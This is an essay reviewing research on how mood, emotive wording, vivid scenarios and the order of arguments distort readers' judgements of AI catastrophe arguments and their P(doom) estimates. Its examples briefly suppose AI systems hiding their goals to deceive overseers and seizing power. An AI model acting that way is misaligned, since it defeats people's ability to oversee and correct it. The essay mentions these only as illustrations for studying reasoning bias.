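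Studies of anger have produced conflicting results. Petty and Briñol describe one in which angry people scrutinised arguments more than people in a neutral state, and another in which they scrutinised them less than worried people. In their own later experiments, the effect of anger depended on what people were focusing on. When participants first completed words related to thinking, which the researchers expected to draw attention to the certainty that anger involves, angry people scrutinised a message less than surprised people. When they completed words about feelings instead, angry people scrutinised it more. Our reader therefore can't infer from her anger alone whether she is reading closely.

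### How well the finding has held up

Other researchers got results similar to those of Bless and colleagues, both before 1990 and soon after. Moore, Sinclair and Lovsin found the same pattern in the attitudes of 144 students (*Mood State, Issue Involvement, and Argument Strength on Responses to Persuasive Appeals*, 2007). Whether the issue was personally important to the students made no difference to these attitudes, so a cheerful reader can't assume that caring about AI will make her careful.

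Hughes (2006), in *Negative Affect as a Danger Signal*, tried to replicate the original result with 183 participants and a proposal for a compulsory statistics course. Participants in a neutral mood noticed that the strong message was stronger, but those in a negative mood didn't. Hughes had no happy group, so this doesn't contradict the finding that happy people are less careful, but it counts against the idea that a bad mood makes people more careful than usual.

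Hughes also describes an experiment by Sinclair and colleagues that used the weather to vary people's moods. It reproduced the original pattern, but when the researchers reminded people that weather can affect mood, the strength of the arguments mattered and mood no longer did. If this is reliable, our reader may be able to reduce the effect by considering whether the weather is affecting their mood.

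These experiments were small. Bless and colleagues had nine or ten students per group on average, and Moore and colleagues had 18. With groups that small, chance can easily create or hide a difference between moods.

FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, describes a larger test of the design itself, a replication attempt with 2,365 people. Participants found strong arguments more compelling than weak ones, as expected. But the replication did not reliably reproduce the original study's other finding, that this gap was wider among people who enjoy thinking hard. If the gap measures scrutiny, these people should be among the first to show a wider one. The replication didn't study mood, but it gives some reason to doubt subtle findings that rely on the same design.

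Asking people directly about an argument's quality does not remove the influence of their prior beliefs. FORRT's *Successful replications* includes a 2026 finding by Deans-Browne and Singmann that these beliefs influence how good an everyday argument seems more than its actual quality does. Even if mood left the students' ratings unchanged, a reader who already expects catastrophe, or already dismisses it, can still badly misjudge an argument.

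### When the text supplies the emotion

Most of these experiments induced emotion unrelated to the judgement (incidental emotion), whereas a frightening AI scenario produces emotion about the risk being judged (integral emotion). *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (Chen, Greschner and colleagues, 2025) tested whether emotional wording makes bad reasoning harder to spot.

They started with 200 short fallacious arguments, 40 of each of five types: faulty generalisation, attacks on the person, appeals to popularity, false causation and circular reasoning. They had four language models write 800 emotional versions while trying to keep the logic the same. In some versions, the models added a personal story or a vivid image. One original argument was that ferrets must make wonderful companions because more people are keeping them, and a model added a description of the joy of watching them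 play. In other versions, the models inserted loaded words such as "tragically" or "heartbreakingly" into the argument itself.

For each argument, three people reported the emotion they felt most strongly, chose a fallacy type or "none", and rated how convincing the argument was. Chen and colleagues measured accuracy with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is lowered by both missed fallacies and wrong labels. F1 fell from 0.563 for the originals to an average of about 0.48 for the emotional versions, a relative drop of 14.5%. The share of arguments that people recognised as fallacious at all fell less, from about 91% to 86%.

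The emotional versions were only 0.04 standard deviations more convincing. Readers could therefore become worse at spotting a mistake without finding the argument much more convincing. Roughly the opposite happened to Bless and colleagues' happy students, who recognised weak arguments but found them convincing anyway.

Loaded words added the least text, but for three of the four models they lowered accuracy more than stories or images did. Chen and colleagues suggest that a reader can separate an added story from the original argument, whereas loaded words are mixed in with the reasoning. This explanation is tentative because, on average, stories lowered accuracy as much as loaded words did.

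If the explanation is right, emotive words in the premises may be more of a problem than a frightening opening scene. In "Ruthless AI agents will inevitably seize power", the words "ruthless" and "inevitably" each make a claim that needs support, but they are easy to read as emphasis. Dismissals can also use emotive words. "Only hysterical doomsayers lose sleep over this" attacks the people who are worried without giving a reason to think they are wrong.

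The emotions people felt were also linked to their accuracy. The table shows F1 scores averaged over individual readers. The earlier scores used the combined verdict of three readers, so the two sets aren't directly comparable.

| Emotion the reader felt most strongly | F1 |
|---|---|
| Enjoyment | 0.528 |
| Anger | 0.501 |
| Surprise | 0.464 |
| Disgust | 0.461 |
| None | 0.437 |
| Sadness | 0.337 |
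| Fear | 0.283 |

Frightened readers were significantly worse at spotting flaws in arguments than readers who felt no emotion. The result for sadness just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.054). Readers who felt enjoyment appeared to do better than those who felt no emotion, but the difference could easily be chance. Readers also found arguments more convincing when they felt fear, sadness or enjoyment. A frightening scenario about AI may therefore persuade readers partly because they miss its flaws. An amusing dismissal of AI risk may also persuade them, even though they are quite good at spotting its flaws.

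However, Chen and colleagues did not assign these feelings at random, so readers might have felt afraid because they missed a flaw. An argument for a frightening conclusion is more alarming if it seems sound. People also reported fear less often than any other emotion, and readers barely agreed on which emotion an argument produced.

The 14.5% drop is more reliable, because it comes from comparing the originals with their rewritten versions. But in an earlier check, the models preserved the fallacy in only 89% of rewrites. Although Chen and colleagues then kept the better models and techniques, some answers they counted as wrong may still have correctly described an altered argument. Because all the originals were fallacious, the study also can't show whether emotional wording makes people worse at telling good arguments from bad or just less inclined to call anything a fallacy.

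These were also short textbook examples, and readers gave them the lowest convincingness rating 59% of the time. An essay on AI risk may take 20 pages to reach its conclusion, and its weaknesses are more often unsupported premises than textbook fallacies.

### Do sad readers think more carefully?

In Bless and colleagues' experiments, sad students seemed to scrutinise arguments more than happy students did, but Chen and colleagues found that sad readers were worse at identifying fallacies than readers who felt enjoyment. These results conflict less than they seem to, partly because the tasks differed. Chen and colleagues told everyone to look for fallacies. In Bless and colleagues' first experiment, happy students who were told to attend to the arguments distinguished strong from weak ones about as much as sad students did without being told. If sad people's main advantage is that they scrutinise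 arguments without being prompted, prompting everyone should remove much of that advantage.

That could explain why sadness didn't help Chen and colleagues' readers, but not why it might have hurt them. The source of the emotion may matter. The students had written about their own lives and then heard about fees, whereas Chen and colleagues' readers reported sadness about the argument they were judging. That sadness may have distracted them or made the conclusion seem truer, or they may have been sad because they had already accepted the conclusion. Hughes found that participants in a negative mood failed to distinguish strong messages from weak ones, which suggests that a bad mood from another source can also do harm.

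Careful thinkers also tend to make judgements that match their mood. Petty and Briñol describe a study of people who enjoy thinking hard. Sad participants found a message more persuasive when it warned of sad consequences, and angry participants when it warned of angering ones. A gloomy reader who thinks hard about a frightening scenario may therefore just have more gloomy thoughts on which to base a judgement.

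To settle the question, researchers would have to randomly assign both mood and emotional wording, and include sound arguments as well as fallacies. Until then, the reader has no good reason to trust the judgement they made of the argument on Sunday over the one they made on Thursday.

### Scenarios that make a risk feel close

Many writers on AI risk describe a possible catastrophe as a story, with dates, places and characters. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied a more personal version of this technique in *The As-If Machine*. They built an AI system that helps people write a story about a future event in their own lives. The event was a 14-month wait for a specialist because of cuts to science funding in one experiment (1,007 people) and a cyberattack on satellites in the other (894 people). Some participants instead read an expert's story on the same topic, and others used the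 system to write about something unrelated.

Personal stories made both risks feel closer than unrelated writing did, by 0.80 standard deviations for science funding and 0.90 for satellites. They also made the risks feel closer than the expert's story did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations respectively.

Effects on policy views were less consistent. Support for satellite security rose by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the expert's story and 0.67 compared with unrelated writing. For science funding, the increases were 0.16 and 0.10, and the second was not statistically significant. The effects on both closeness and policy views were generally larger among people who knew less about the topic. If the same is true of AI, a vivid scenario will influence newcomers most, and they are also the least able to check it.

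An event can feel close without being likely. Ashkinaze and colleagues asked people whether they could imagine being affected and whether the issue felt relevant to their lives, but not how probable the event was. A reader who pictures losing her job and then her home to competent non-aligned agents gains no evidence about whether people will manage to give AI systems acceptable goals. Some participants also became so absorbed in their own predicament that they lost sight of the wider policy question.

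But people can also learn something from a scenario. Many participants said the satellite story had shown them how much they depended on satellites, such as for card payments. If a reader learns from an AI scenario that banks and power companies already rely on a few AI systems, she may have a good reason to change her estimate. She can state that reason without the story and judge it separately.

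Vivid details also give readers something to doubt. Some participants found the 14-month wait the most effective part of the story, while others found it unbelievable. One called the satellite story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". A reader who rejects an AI scenario because one date or invention seems absurd may be making the opposite mistake to someone who accepts it because it feels real, since the general argument may not depend on that detail.

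## When the first or the last argument counts for more

Suppose our reader plans to read the argument from competent non-aligned agents and then a sceptical reply to it. If she weighs the evidence properly, she would end with the same P(doom) if she read them in the opposite order. In experiments, the order often affects people's judgements, though many experiments have found no effect. A century of research has produced no general rule about which side gains. The last argument tends to count for more when people revise their opinions as they go, or when time passes between the two sides. The first tends to count for more when people think hard about two clearly separated sides, or when they give their judgement only some time after hearing both.

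### The law of primacy

In 1925, the psychologist Frederick Lund proposed a "law of primacy in persuasion", according to which the side that people hear first has the advantage. His participants read arguments for and against equal political rights, protective tariffs and monogamy. They reported their attitudes before reading, after reading one side, and after reading both. On all three issues, the side they read first had more influence on their final attitudes (described in Mozuraitis, Chambers and Daneman, 2016, *Verbal Ability, Argument Order, and Attitude Formation*).

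Others got different results. In 1950, Cromwell tested arguments about whether the US government should provide universal medical care and whether it should require arbitration of labour disputes. The second side had more influence when both sides had strong arguments, but order made no difference when both had weak ones. In 1957, Hovland and Mandell reviewed the early experiments and concluded that Lund's law does not always hold. They pointed out that the experiments differed in their attitude scales, in when they measured attitudes, and in how much the topics mattered to participants.

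When neither argument moves people much, as with Cromwell's weak arguments, their order has little effect. Our reader might compare two glib opinion pieces about AI, find that the order made no difference to her, and wrongly conclude that she is immune to order effects. Two good essays could still affect her differently depending on which she read first.

### Delays between the arguments and before the judgement

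In 1959, Norman Miller and Donald Campbell tested whether timing could explain the conflicting results. They edited the transcript of a damages case about a defective vaporiser (described in LibreTexts' *Primacy and Recency Effects*) so that all the material for the plaintiff was in one block and all the material for the defendant in another. Participants heard the second block either straight after the first or a week later, and judged the case either immediately afterwards or after another week.

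| Gap between the two sides | Gap before the judgement | Side with more influence |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Neither |
| None | A week | First |
| A week | None | Last |
| A week | A week | Neither |

The experiment was based on the idea that persuasion works much like memory. In his encyclopedia entry *Primacy/Recency Effects*, Smith explains that a first message may interfere with how people take in a second one that follows immediately. If a week separates the messages, the first has faded while the second is still fresh. But people forget quickly at first and more slowly later, so after another week the second message has faded too, and neither has much of an advantage.

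Smith notes that later findings were less straightforward than this explanation suggests, and that memory predicted persuasion poorly. People who remember more of one side's points aren't reliably more likely to agree with it. Our reader therefore can't check for an order effect by testing how much of each text she remembers.

### How hard people think

People who hear the same two opposing messages at the same intervals sometimes favour the first and sometimes the last. In *Message Order Effects in Persuasion*, Haugtvedt and Wegener (1994) proposed that this depends on how much people think about the messages. They ran two experiments that varied the order of the messages and how relevant the topic was to the participants. The first message had more influence on the final judgement when conditions encouraged a lot of thought, and the second had more when conditions encouraged little.

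Thinking harder can make people more vulnerable to a primacy effect. The usual explanation is that people who think hard about the arguments form an opinion early and then test later arguments against it, which helps them find reasons to discount the other side. People who think less form an opinion only when asked, and then rely on whatever they heard most recently.

A 1990 mock-jury experiment by Kassin and colleagues, described by Mozuraitis and colleagues, fits this explanation. Participants watched an ambiguous videotaped confession. One side presented it as supporting its case, and the other side then argued that it supported the opposite conclusion. Participants who enjoyed thinking hard tended to keep the first interpretation, while the others tended to adopt the second.

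An early argument can also change how good a later one seems. *Sequential information processing in persuasion* (Linne, Hildebrandt and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a restaurant whose short menu would normally count against it. Someone who has just read that the restaurant uses only fresh ingredients may take the short menu as a further sign of freshness. Similarly, a reader who has just accepted that AI systems will hide their goals may see a system's good behaviour as evidence of deception, while a reader who starts with the good behaviour may see it as evidence that training works.

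Linne and colleagues expect this only when the later information can plausibly be interpreted that way. If it plainly contradicts the earlier information, people may react against their first impression and give the later information a more extreme meaning than it would have on its own. Nobody yet knows how large the contradiction must be, so the theory can fit either result after the fact. It is more useful for explaining how an order effect might arise than for predicting its direction.

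The effect of order also depends on how the arguments are grouped. In 2001, Richard Petty and colleagues had participants read arguments for and against a proposed exam policy. When the arguments were in two labelled groups, one for and one against, participants who were more motivated to think showed a stronger primacy effect (the first arguments counted for more). Without these groups, the participants most motivated to think were more susceptible to recency effects (the last arguments counted for more).

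One possible reason is that labels show a careful reader where one side's case ends, which makes it natural to form an opinion there. Without labels, she may keep an open mind for longer. If so, an essay that makes its whole case before turning to objections encourages a primacy effect in attentive readers, while one that answers each objection as it arises may not.

A small experiment by Mozuraitis and colleagues counts against the simple rule suggested above for people who enjoy thinking hard. Its 32 participants, nearly all undergraduates, read four arguments on each side about compulsory voting and about genetic engineering in food production. How much they enjoyed thinking made no difference to the effect of order, but their verbal ability did. Weaker readers favoured the side they had read last, while stronger readers showed no order effect. Participants couldn't go back to an earlier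 page, which probably made it harder for the weaker readers to combine the two sides. With so few people, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of enjoying thinking, but it raises the possibility that some recency effects come from failing to keep the first side in mind.

### A formula for recency

Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn's belief-adjustment model (1992) is the best-known attempt to predict order effects mathematically. It describes a person who starts with a belief and adjusts it after each piece of evidence. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, write the general form as follows:

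new belief = old belief + weight × (strength of the evidence − reference point)

In the version that suits arguments for and against a claim, the reference point is zero. Strength runs from 0 to 1 for arguments in favour and from 0 to −1 for arguments against. The weight depends on how much room the old belief leaves for movement:

- for an argument in favour, weight = sensitivity × (1 − old belief)
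- for an argument against, weight = sensitivity × old belief

Sensitivity also runs from 0 to 1 and measures how readily the person responds to that kind of evidence. Suppose our reader has full sensitivity (1) to both kinds, starts at 50%, and reads two opposed arguments of strength 0.6. The argument for catastrophe moves her 60% of the way from her current estimate to 100%, and the argument against moves her 60% of the way from her current estimate to 0%.

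| Order | Start | After the first argument | After the second argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| For, then against | 50% | 50 + 0.6 × 50 = 80% | 80 − 0.6 × 80 = 32% |
| Against, then for | 50% | 50 − 0.6 × 50 = 20% | 20 + 0.6 × 80 = 68% |

Her final judgements differ by 36 points depending on the order in which she reads the same two arguments, and the last argument counts for more each time. When she reads the argument for catastrophe first, her belief is higher by the time she reads the argument against it, which then lowers it by 48 points instead of the 30 it would have removed at the start. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993), in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, call this a contrast or surprise effect. The more strongly someone believes something, the more negative information lowers that belief and the less positive information raises it.

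By Bayes' rule, an argument of strength 0.6 has the same effect at 50% as evidence of 4 to 1. But an opposing argument of the same strength takes the reader in the model from 80% down to 32%, which would require evidence of 8.5 to 1 for the other side. Her error is to treat the second argument as more than twice as strong just because she has read one that disagrees with it.

If the two arguments have strengths a and b, ignoring their signs, and the reader is fully sensitive to both, the two orders should produce final beliefs that differ by a × b, whatever the starting point. Two arguments of strength 0.6 produce a gap of 0.36, or 36 points, while two of strength 0.2 produce a gap of only 4 points. This agrees with Cromwell's finding that order mattered for strong arguments but not for weak ones. Lower sensitivity also shrinks the gap. A reader with a sensitivity of 0.5 to both sides treats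 arguments of strength 0.6 as if their strength were 0.3, so the gap falls to 9 points.

If both arguments are on the same side, the model predicts no order effect. Someone who starts at 50% and reads favourable arguments of strength 0.6 and 0.3 reaches 86% in either order. A reader who works through several warnings in a row, or several dismissals, therefore has less reason to worry about their order than one who alternates between the two, although hearing only one side is a separate problem.

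Experiments support the main prediction. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports that people showed recency effects when the evidence conflicted, and that the effects were larger when the conflicting items were further apart in value. The effects remained after training meant to help participants understand the task. Practice may not prevent order effects either. *Learning from examples does not prevent order effects in belief revision* (2010) describes three experiments in which participants classified aircraft as hostile or commercial from two pieces of information and learned from many examples how well each piece predicted the answer. The order of the information still affected their beliefs broadly as Hogarth and Einhorn had predicted.

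The model handles small probabilities badly. A reader who starts at 10% can move up by 90 points but down by only 10. After two opposed arguments, each of strength 0.6, she ends at about 26% if the argument against comes last and 62% if the argument for does. Both are far above 10%, although the arguments are supposed to be equally strong. Someone who starts at 90% ends far below it in both orders. It's hard to believe that a balanced debate would move most people this much, so the model is a better guide to the direction of an order effect than to a reader's final P(doom).

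Recency can also have a simpler cause. Someone who gives too little weight to what she already believed loses part of the first argument's effect each time she updates. *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating* explains how this produces a recency effect when people guess which box a series of coloured beads came from. Suppose our reader keeps only 80% of her log-odds at each step. Evidence favouring catastrophe 4 to 1 adds 1.39 and takes her from 50% to 80%. She then carries forward only 1.11, subtracts 1.39 for equally strong opposing evidence, and ends at 43%. In the reverse order she ends at 57%. She weighs each new argument correctly, and the whole error comes from forgetting or discounting her previous conclusion.

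### Why one judgement at the end can differ

So far the reader has updated after each argument, which Hogarth and Einhorn call a step-by-step response. In what they call an end-of-sequence response, she reads everything and then gives a single judgement. She may then combine the arguments before she adjusts her belief. In the example, strengths of 0.6 and −0.6 add up to zero, so she stays at 50% in either order. The contrast effect disappears because she never reaches an extreme belief of 80% or 20% before taking the other argument into account.

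A reader who makes a single judgement after reading both arguments can still show a primacy effect, giving more weight to the first. She might start from her first impression and only adjust it for later arguments, or become less attentive as she reads. Suppose both arguments have a strength of 0.6, but tiredness makes her treat the second as having a strength of 0.4. If she reads the argument for catastrophe first, the total is 0.2 in its favour. Starting from a belief of 50%, she moves by half that total, or 10 percentage points, and ends at 60%. In the reverse order she ends at 40%.

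But people who give only one answer may still start judging before the end. Complicated material is difficult to combine all at once, and Hogarth and Einhorn predicted recency effects for it whether or not anyone asks for judgements along the way. Long essays about AI are complicated, so our reader may form an interim rating in her head even if she doesn't write one down.

Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie argued that people who give one verdict at the end of a trial build a story that makes sense of the evidence. In their experiments, these people did not update by Bayes' rule or by keeping a simple running total. Someone who reads the whole literature before estimating P(doom) might likewise look for the most coherent story about the future. She may avoid the contrast effect but give that story too much weight, whether it ends in disaster or in prosperity.

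### When no one asked for an interim rating

*Combining Order and Consistency Effects in Two-Sided Messages* (Liekefett and Becker, 2026) directly tested whether a question halfway through can create an order effect. The participants, 1,124 people in Germany across three experiments, all believed homeopathy works better than a placebo. They read one text about individual studies that seemed to support homeopathy and another explaining the scientific consensus that it works no better than a placebo.

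In the first two experiments, people who read the texts rated how trustworthy research on homeopathy was, both between the texts and at the end. Those who read the supportive studies first gave higher ratings at the halfway point (5.63 out of 7, compared with 4.81 in the second experiment). They were also more likely to say at the end that homeopathy doesn't work, by 16 percentage points in the first experiment and 15 in the second. This was a recency effect, since they read the consensus last.

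The third experiment, with 516 people, repeated the comparison but left out the halfway rating for some participants. With the rating, reading the supportive studies first raised the share who gave up their belief by 18 points. Without it, the same order lowered the share by 3 points, which could easily have been chance. The gap between those two effects was about 20 points and statistically significant (p = 0.012).

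There are two plausible explanations. The rating may have encouraged participants to update step by step, which should produce a recency effect in Hogarth and Einhorn's model. Liekefett and Becker instead favour the explanation that people want to be consistent. Someone who has just called research on homeopathy trustworthy can't easily dismiss it when it turns out to count against her belief. In line with this, participants who gave up their belief tended to keep trusting the research, while those who kept their belief tended to trust it less than before.

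The two explanations lead to different advice about estimating P(doom). If any pause to update causes the problem, our reader should avoid interim ratings of any kind. If the cause is a wish to be consistent, the effect depends on what she rates. Rating a source as trustworthy may make her more willing to accept its next claims, while rating the conclusion as likely may make her more willing to defend that conclusion.

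Some evidence suggests that committing to a conclusion early can favour the first argument. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* reports that students playing jurors were influenced by tentative verdicts they had given earlier. Lund also asked people for their attitudes after the first side, and he found that the first side had more influence. His result is hard to reconcile with the belief-adjustment model, which predicts that the last argument will count for more when people report an opinion after each side.

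*Preempting polarization* (Kashner and Stalinski, 2024) found a similar pattern among 851 Republicans, most of whom were unfamiliar with net neutrality, the principle that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. Participants watched videos of arguments on both sides and wrote a short statement about which side convinced them. They learned either before or after the videos that Republicans opposed the policy and Democrats supported it. Those who watched the videos first gave 21.6% of a 50-cent bonus to a charity that campaigns for net neutrality, compared with 14.7% among those who learned the party positions first. The difference in support for the policy was still there in a follow-up survey several weeks later.

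Both groups had the same information by the time they decided. Those who saw the arguments first wrote down an opinion before they learned that their party disagreed with it, which may have made the opinion harder to abandon. But the experiment can't separate the effect of writing from the effect of seeing the arguments first. When Kashner and Stalinski repeated the experiment with 841 Democrats, order had no detectable effect on donations, perhaps because most of them favoured the policy anyway.

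The homeopathy result has limits too. Liekefett and Becker planned in advance to compare the two orders among participants who gave a halfway rating, but they did not plan the comparison with participants who gave no halfway rating. Each group had only about a hundred people, so an order effect of several points could have gone unnoticed among those who gave no halfway rating. The texts were also unequal, since one described a few studies and the other the whole body of evidence. Two essays about AI risk by people who disagree about what the evidence shows may have different effects. Still, the experiment is a good reason to assume that a halfway question can change the final answer.

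### Juries and bad news

Trials have a fixed order, so many researchers have studied order effects in mock juries. *The effect of evidence order on jurors' verdicts* (2021) reports a series of experiments in which participants read about a homicide trial with two strong and two weak pieces of evidence. More of them voted guilty when the last piece was strong than when it was weak, which is a recency effect. The effect persisted when the researchers changed which kinds of evidence were strong, for example by making DNA evidence weak in one trial and strong in another. A final experiment with a different trial and six pieces of evidence also found a recency effect and no primacy effect.

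This result differs slightly from the one the worked example predicts. If a weak piece of evidence still points towards guilt, it should raise a juror's belief a little wherever it comes, and order shouldn't matter. The jurors may instead have been averaging, like the person who moves halfway towards each new opinion. Suppose a juror starts at 50%, and the strong piece alone would suggest 95% and the weak one 60%. If she hears the strong piece first, she ends at about 66%, because the weak piece then lowers her estimate. If she hears it last, she ends at 75%. In the same way, an author who ends a strong case for AI risk with a weak extra argument may leave readers less worried than if she had stopped earlier, and a sceptic who ends with her weakest objection may leave them less reassured.

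People can also treat a weak argument as evidence for the other side, and this can be reasonable. Barnett and colleagues showed this with a game in which contestants tried to convince a judge that five hidden sticks were longer or shorter than average. Each contestant could reveal one stick. Participants playing the judge saw a stick that only just supported the contestant's case. Those who expected contestants to reveal their best evidence inferred that this one had nothing better to show, and moved away from the contestant's conclusion, to about 35 on a 100-point scale where 50 was neutral. The others stayed at about 50.

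In the game, the judge knew what each contestant wanted and that each had seen all five sticks. The inference is much less reliable for essays on AI, because an author may not know the best argument for her own side, or may have chosen the one that is easiest to explain. So a reader who sees one bad argument for expecting catastrophe, or for dismissing it, learns little about the arguments the author left out.

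Negative material may also affect what follows more than positive material does. In *Dwelling on the Bad*, Burns, Pothos and White (2025) reanalysed data from three earlier studies and ran two new experiments. They found that negative items affected later positive items more than positive items affected later negative ones. This held both when people combined several pieces of information into one judgement and when they answered pairs of supposedly separate questions.

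If this holds for AI risk, reading a frightening essay first should change how readers judge a reassuring one more than the reverse. But either text could count as negative, since the case for catastrophe is negative about the future and a sceptical reply is negative about that case. We can't tell from Burns and colleagues' result which kind of negativity matters to someone who reads both.

### Does expertise protect people?

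The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested whether order effects mainly influence people who are new to a subject or unused to careful argument. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), they presented pairs of moral scenarios in different orders to professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. One pair came from the trolley problem, in which someone can save five people from a runaway trolley by causing the death of one. Many people accept diverting the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person, but reject pushing someone in front of it.

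Order affected the philosophers' judgements about as much as it affected everyone else's. It also affected their later answers about general moral principles, such as whether using someone's death as a means to save others is worse than causing it as a side effect. This is worrying for anyone who relies on experts to check intuitions against principles, because the order of the examples had influenced the principles too. The philosophers could therefore sincerely and skilfully defend a judgement that partly depended on chance.

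In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman looked for conditions under which expertise might reduce order effects. They made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider other versions of the scenario and other ways of describing it, but this didn't reduce the effects. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who said they knew the trolley problem well, had a stable opinion about it or specialised in the issues involved.

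These philosophers were comparing moral scenarios, not weighing evidence for and against a factual claim. Someone who rates two cases may want her answers to be consistent, so her first answer constrains her second. An AI expert also has knowledge that a philosopher judging a trolley case lacks, such as whether a technical premise is false, so she may well be better at judging individual premises. But the experiments give her no reason to think she is better at ignoring which argument came first, and feeling that her view is settled is poor evidence that it is.

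### Predictions for readers of AI risk arguments

The experiments suggest how the order of arguments might affect people who learn about AI risk in some common ways. These predictions are based on research on other topics, and each could be wrong.

Suppose someone reads a book in January arguing that AI will cause a catastrophe, reads a rebuttal in June, and estimates P(doom) that evening. The rebuttal is fresh and the book has faded from her memory, so Miller and Campbell's results predict a recency effect, and her estimate should be lower than if she had read the two in the opposite order. If she waits a few months before estimating, the rebuttal's advantage should shrink. It may also be smaller if she thought hard about the book in January and told her friends that it had convinced her, because she then has a position to defend. If the book is reassuring and the later reply alarming, the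 same effect should make her estimate too high.

At a live debate, the two sides speak on the same evening and the audience usually votes straight away. Miller and Campbell's results predict that the order of speakers makes little difference when there are no delays. If the speeches are long and separate, attentive listeners should lean towards the first speaker, and tired or distracted listeners towards the last. If the speakers keep interrupting each other with short points, attentive listeners may lean towards the last as well. The first speaker should do better if the audience votes a week later. The prediction for live debates is the least certain, because one audience will include all these kinds of listener and a poll between the speeches could push them either way.

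Many people first meet the argument for catastrophe through an article dismissing it. If a newcomer reads the article closely and turns to the full argument the same afternoon, she'll probably look for the flaws she has just read about, and end with a lower P(doom) than if she had read the argument first. If she skims both, the argument for catastrophe should have more influence because it came last. Much also depends on how good the article is. If its main point is that films have warned about robots for decades, and she assumes its author chose the strongest objection available, the article may leave her more worried even before she reads the full argument.

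## What happened when people were given AI risk arguments

Several researchers have given people arguments about AI risk and compared their views before and after. People usually became somewhat more worried, except in one small poll that listed objections below each argument. No published study seems to have randomly assigned readers' moods, or the order of arguments for and against AI risk, and then asked for P(doom). The existing studies therefore show roughly how far such arguments move people, but not how much of that movement is due to low mood or the order of the arguments.

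### Four essays and a placebo

In Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment* (2016), the blogger Scott Alexander invited his readers, especially those who thought AI risk was a stupid subject, to help him test essays about it. The last digit of each person's birth date determined which of five essays they read. Four argued that AI is a serious risk. The fifth, about whether we live in a computer simulation, was a placebo. Alexander removed the authors' names, and only about 10% of readers were fairly sure who had written the essay they read.

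Readers' concern about AI risk rose by an average of 0.5 points on a scale from 1 to 10, according to Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*. People who read one of the four AI essays ended up significantly more concerned than the placebo group, but the essays did not differ significantly from one another. One was jokey and full of graphs, another was dry and academic, and commenters disagreed sharply about which was worst. If tone had a large effect on concern, the essays might have differed more in their results, but the experiment didn't measure how they made people feel.

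He also asked about separate steps in the argument, again on a scale from 1 to 10.

| How likely is it that... | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| people will invent human-level AI before 2100? | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| human-level AI will become superintelligent within 30 years? | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| human-level AI will become superintelligent within a year? | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| a superintelligent AI would turn hostile? | 6.4 | 6.8 |
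| a hostile superintelligence would defeat humans? | 6.8 | 7.1 |

Four of the five answers rose. Alexander expected each essay to have more effect on the steps it emphasised, but he found little sign of this. He suggested that people who became more worried in general may have raised their answers at every step, though he thought the data too noisy to be sure.

If he is right, the pattern resembles Tversky and Johnson's finding that a sad story about one cause of death raised estimates for all the others. It would also mean that our reader can't protect herself by rating each premise separately, because general alarm could raise all her ratings together. But the content of the arguments could also explain the pattern, since someone who learns why an AI system might seek power has a reason to think it more likely both to turn hostile and to win. And one answer didn't rise at all, which we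 wouldn't expect if general alarm were the cause.

The placebo group was an imperfect comparison. Some members guessed that they had the placebo, and one admitted to repeating their earlier answers from memory. That would make the AI essays look more effective. Another member at first took the placebo for a carefully chosen argument about AI risk, and wondered whether this meant that good arguments were scarce. Barnett and colleagues found the same inference in their game with the sticks, and it would also make the essays look more effective.

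On the other hand, a commenter who analysed the data calculated that about 50% of placebo readers had become more persuaded, compared with 62–64% of those who read about AI. It isn't clear which answers the commenter counted. Still, if half of the people who read an irrelevant essay moved towards worry, answering the questions a second time may itself have had some effect. A group that read nothing would have helped to show whether it did.

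A month later, about two-thirds of the rise remained. A mood is unlikely to last a month, so this is some evidence that the essays did more than briefly frighten people. Mood may still have played a role, since people can keep a belief long after the mood in which they formed it. People may also have been repeating answers they remembered from the first survey. Only 2,347 of the 3,627 people who completed that survey completed the second, and they may have differed from those who dropped out.

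Alexander asked only about half of the participants to rate their concern before reading, because he worried that people who did so would stick to their first answer or raise it to please him. He found that the earlier rating made little difference. This minor result may be the most useful one for our reader, since it suggests that she can write down a baseline estimate without much affecting her later one. It is weaker evidence about interim ratings, which come after she has read one side's case.

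The half-point rise has no clear equivalent in P(doom). The scale ran from "very unlikely" to "very likely", so a score of 1 might mean 10% to one person and 0.01% to another. Concern also isn't the same as probability. Four people gave the highest possible scores to human-level AI arriving this century, a superintelligence turning hostile, and that superintelligence winning, but rated their own concern at 1 or 2.

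### When the objections came last

Grace and Young later tested their ten arguments on the American public. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four polls of about 570 people in total, 500 of them in the largest poll. Participants estimated P(doom), read one argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated P(doom) again.

In the first poll, Grace and Young listed counterarguments below each argument. Of the 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 left them unchanged. If the 28 who changed their estimates had been equally likely to raise or lower them, a split this uneven would occur only about 1% of the time. In the largest poll, which left out the counterarguments, 20% of people raised their estimates and 15% lowered them. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points for the real arguments.

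This looks like a recency effect, which the belief-adjustment model would predict. But the first poll both added the counterarguments and placed them last, so we can't tell whether estimates fell because people read the counterarguments or because they read them last. Suppose someone starts at 11%, the median in these polls. She reads an argument that multiplies the odds of catastrophe by 1.5, then counterarguments that halve them. By Bayes' rule, the argument takes her to 16% and the counterarguments take her down to 8.5%. She ends below where she started, but she would have ended at 8.5% in either order.

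To detect an order effect, Grace and Young would have needed another group that read the same counterarguments before the argument. If that group's estimates had fallen just as much, the content would explain the drop. One commenter suggested printing a reply below each counterargument. That might well raise estimates again, but it wouldn't separate the effect of order from that of content, because the reply would add new content and also give the worried side the last word.

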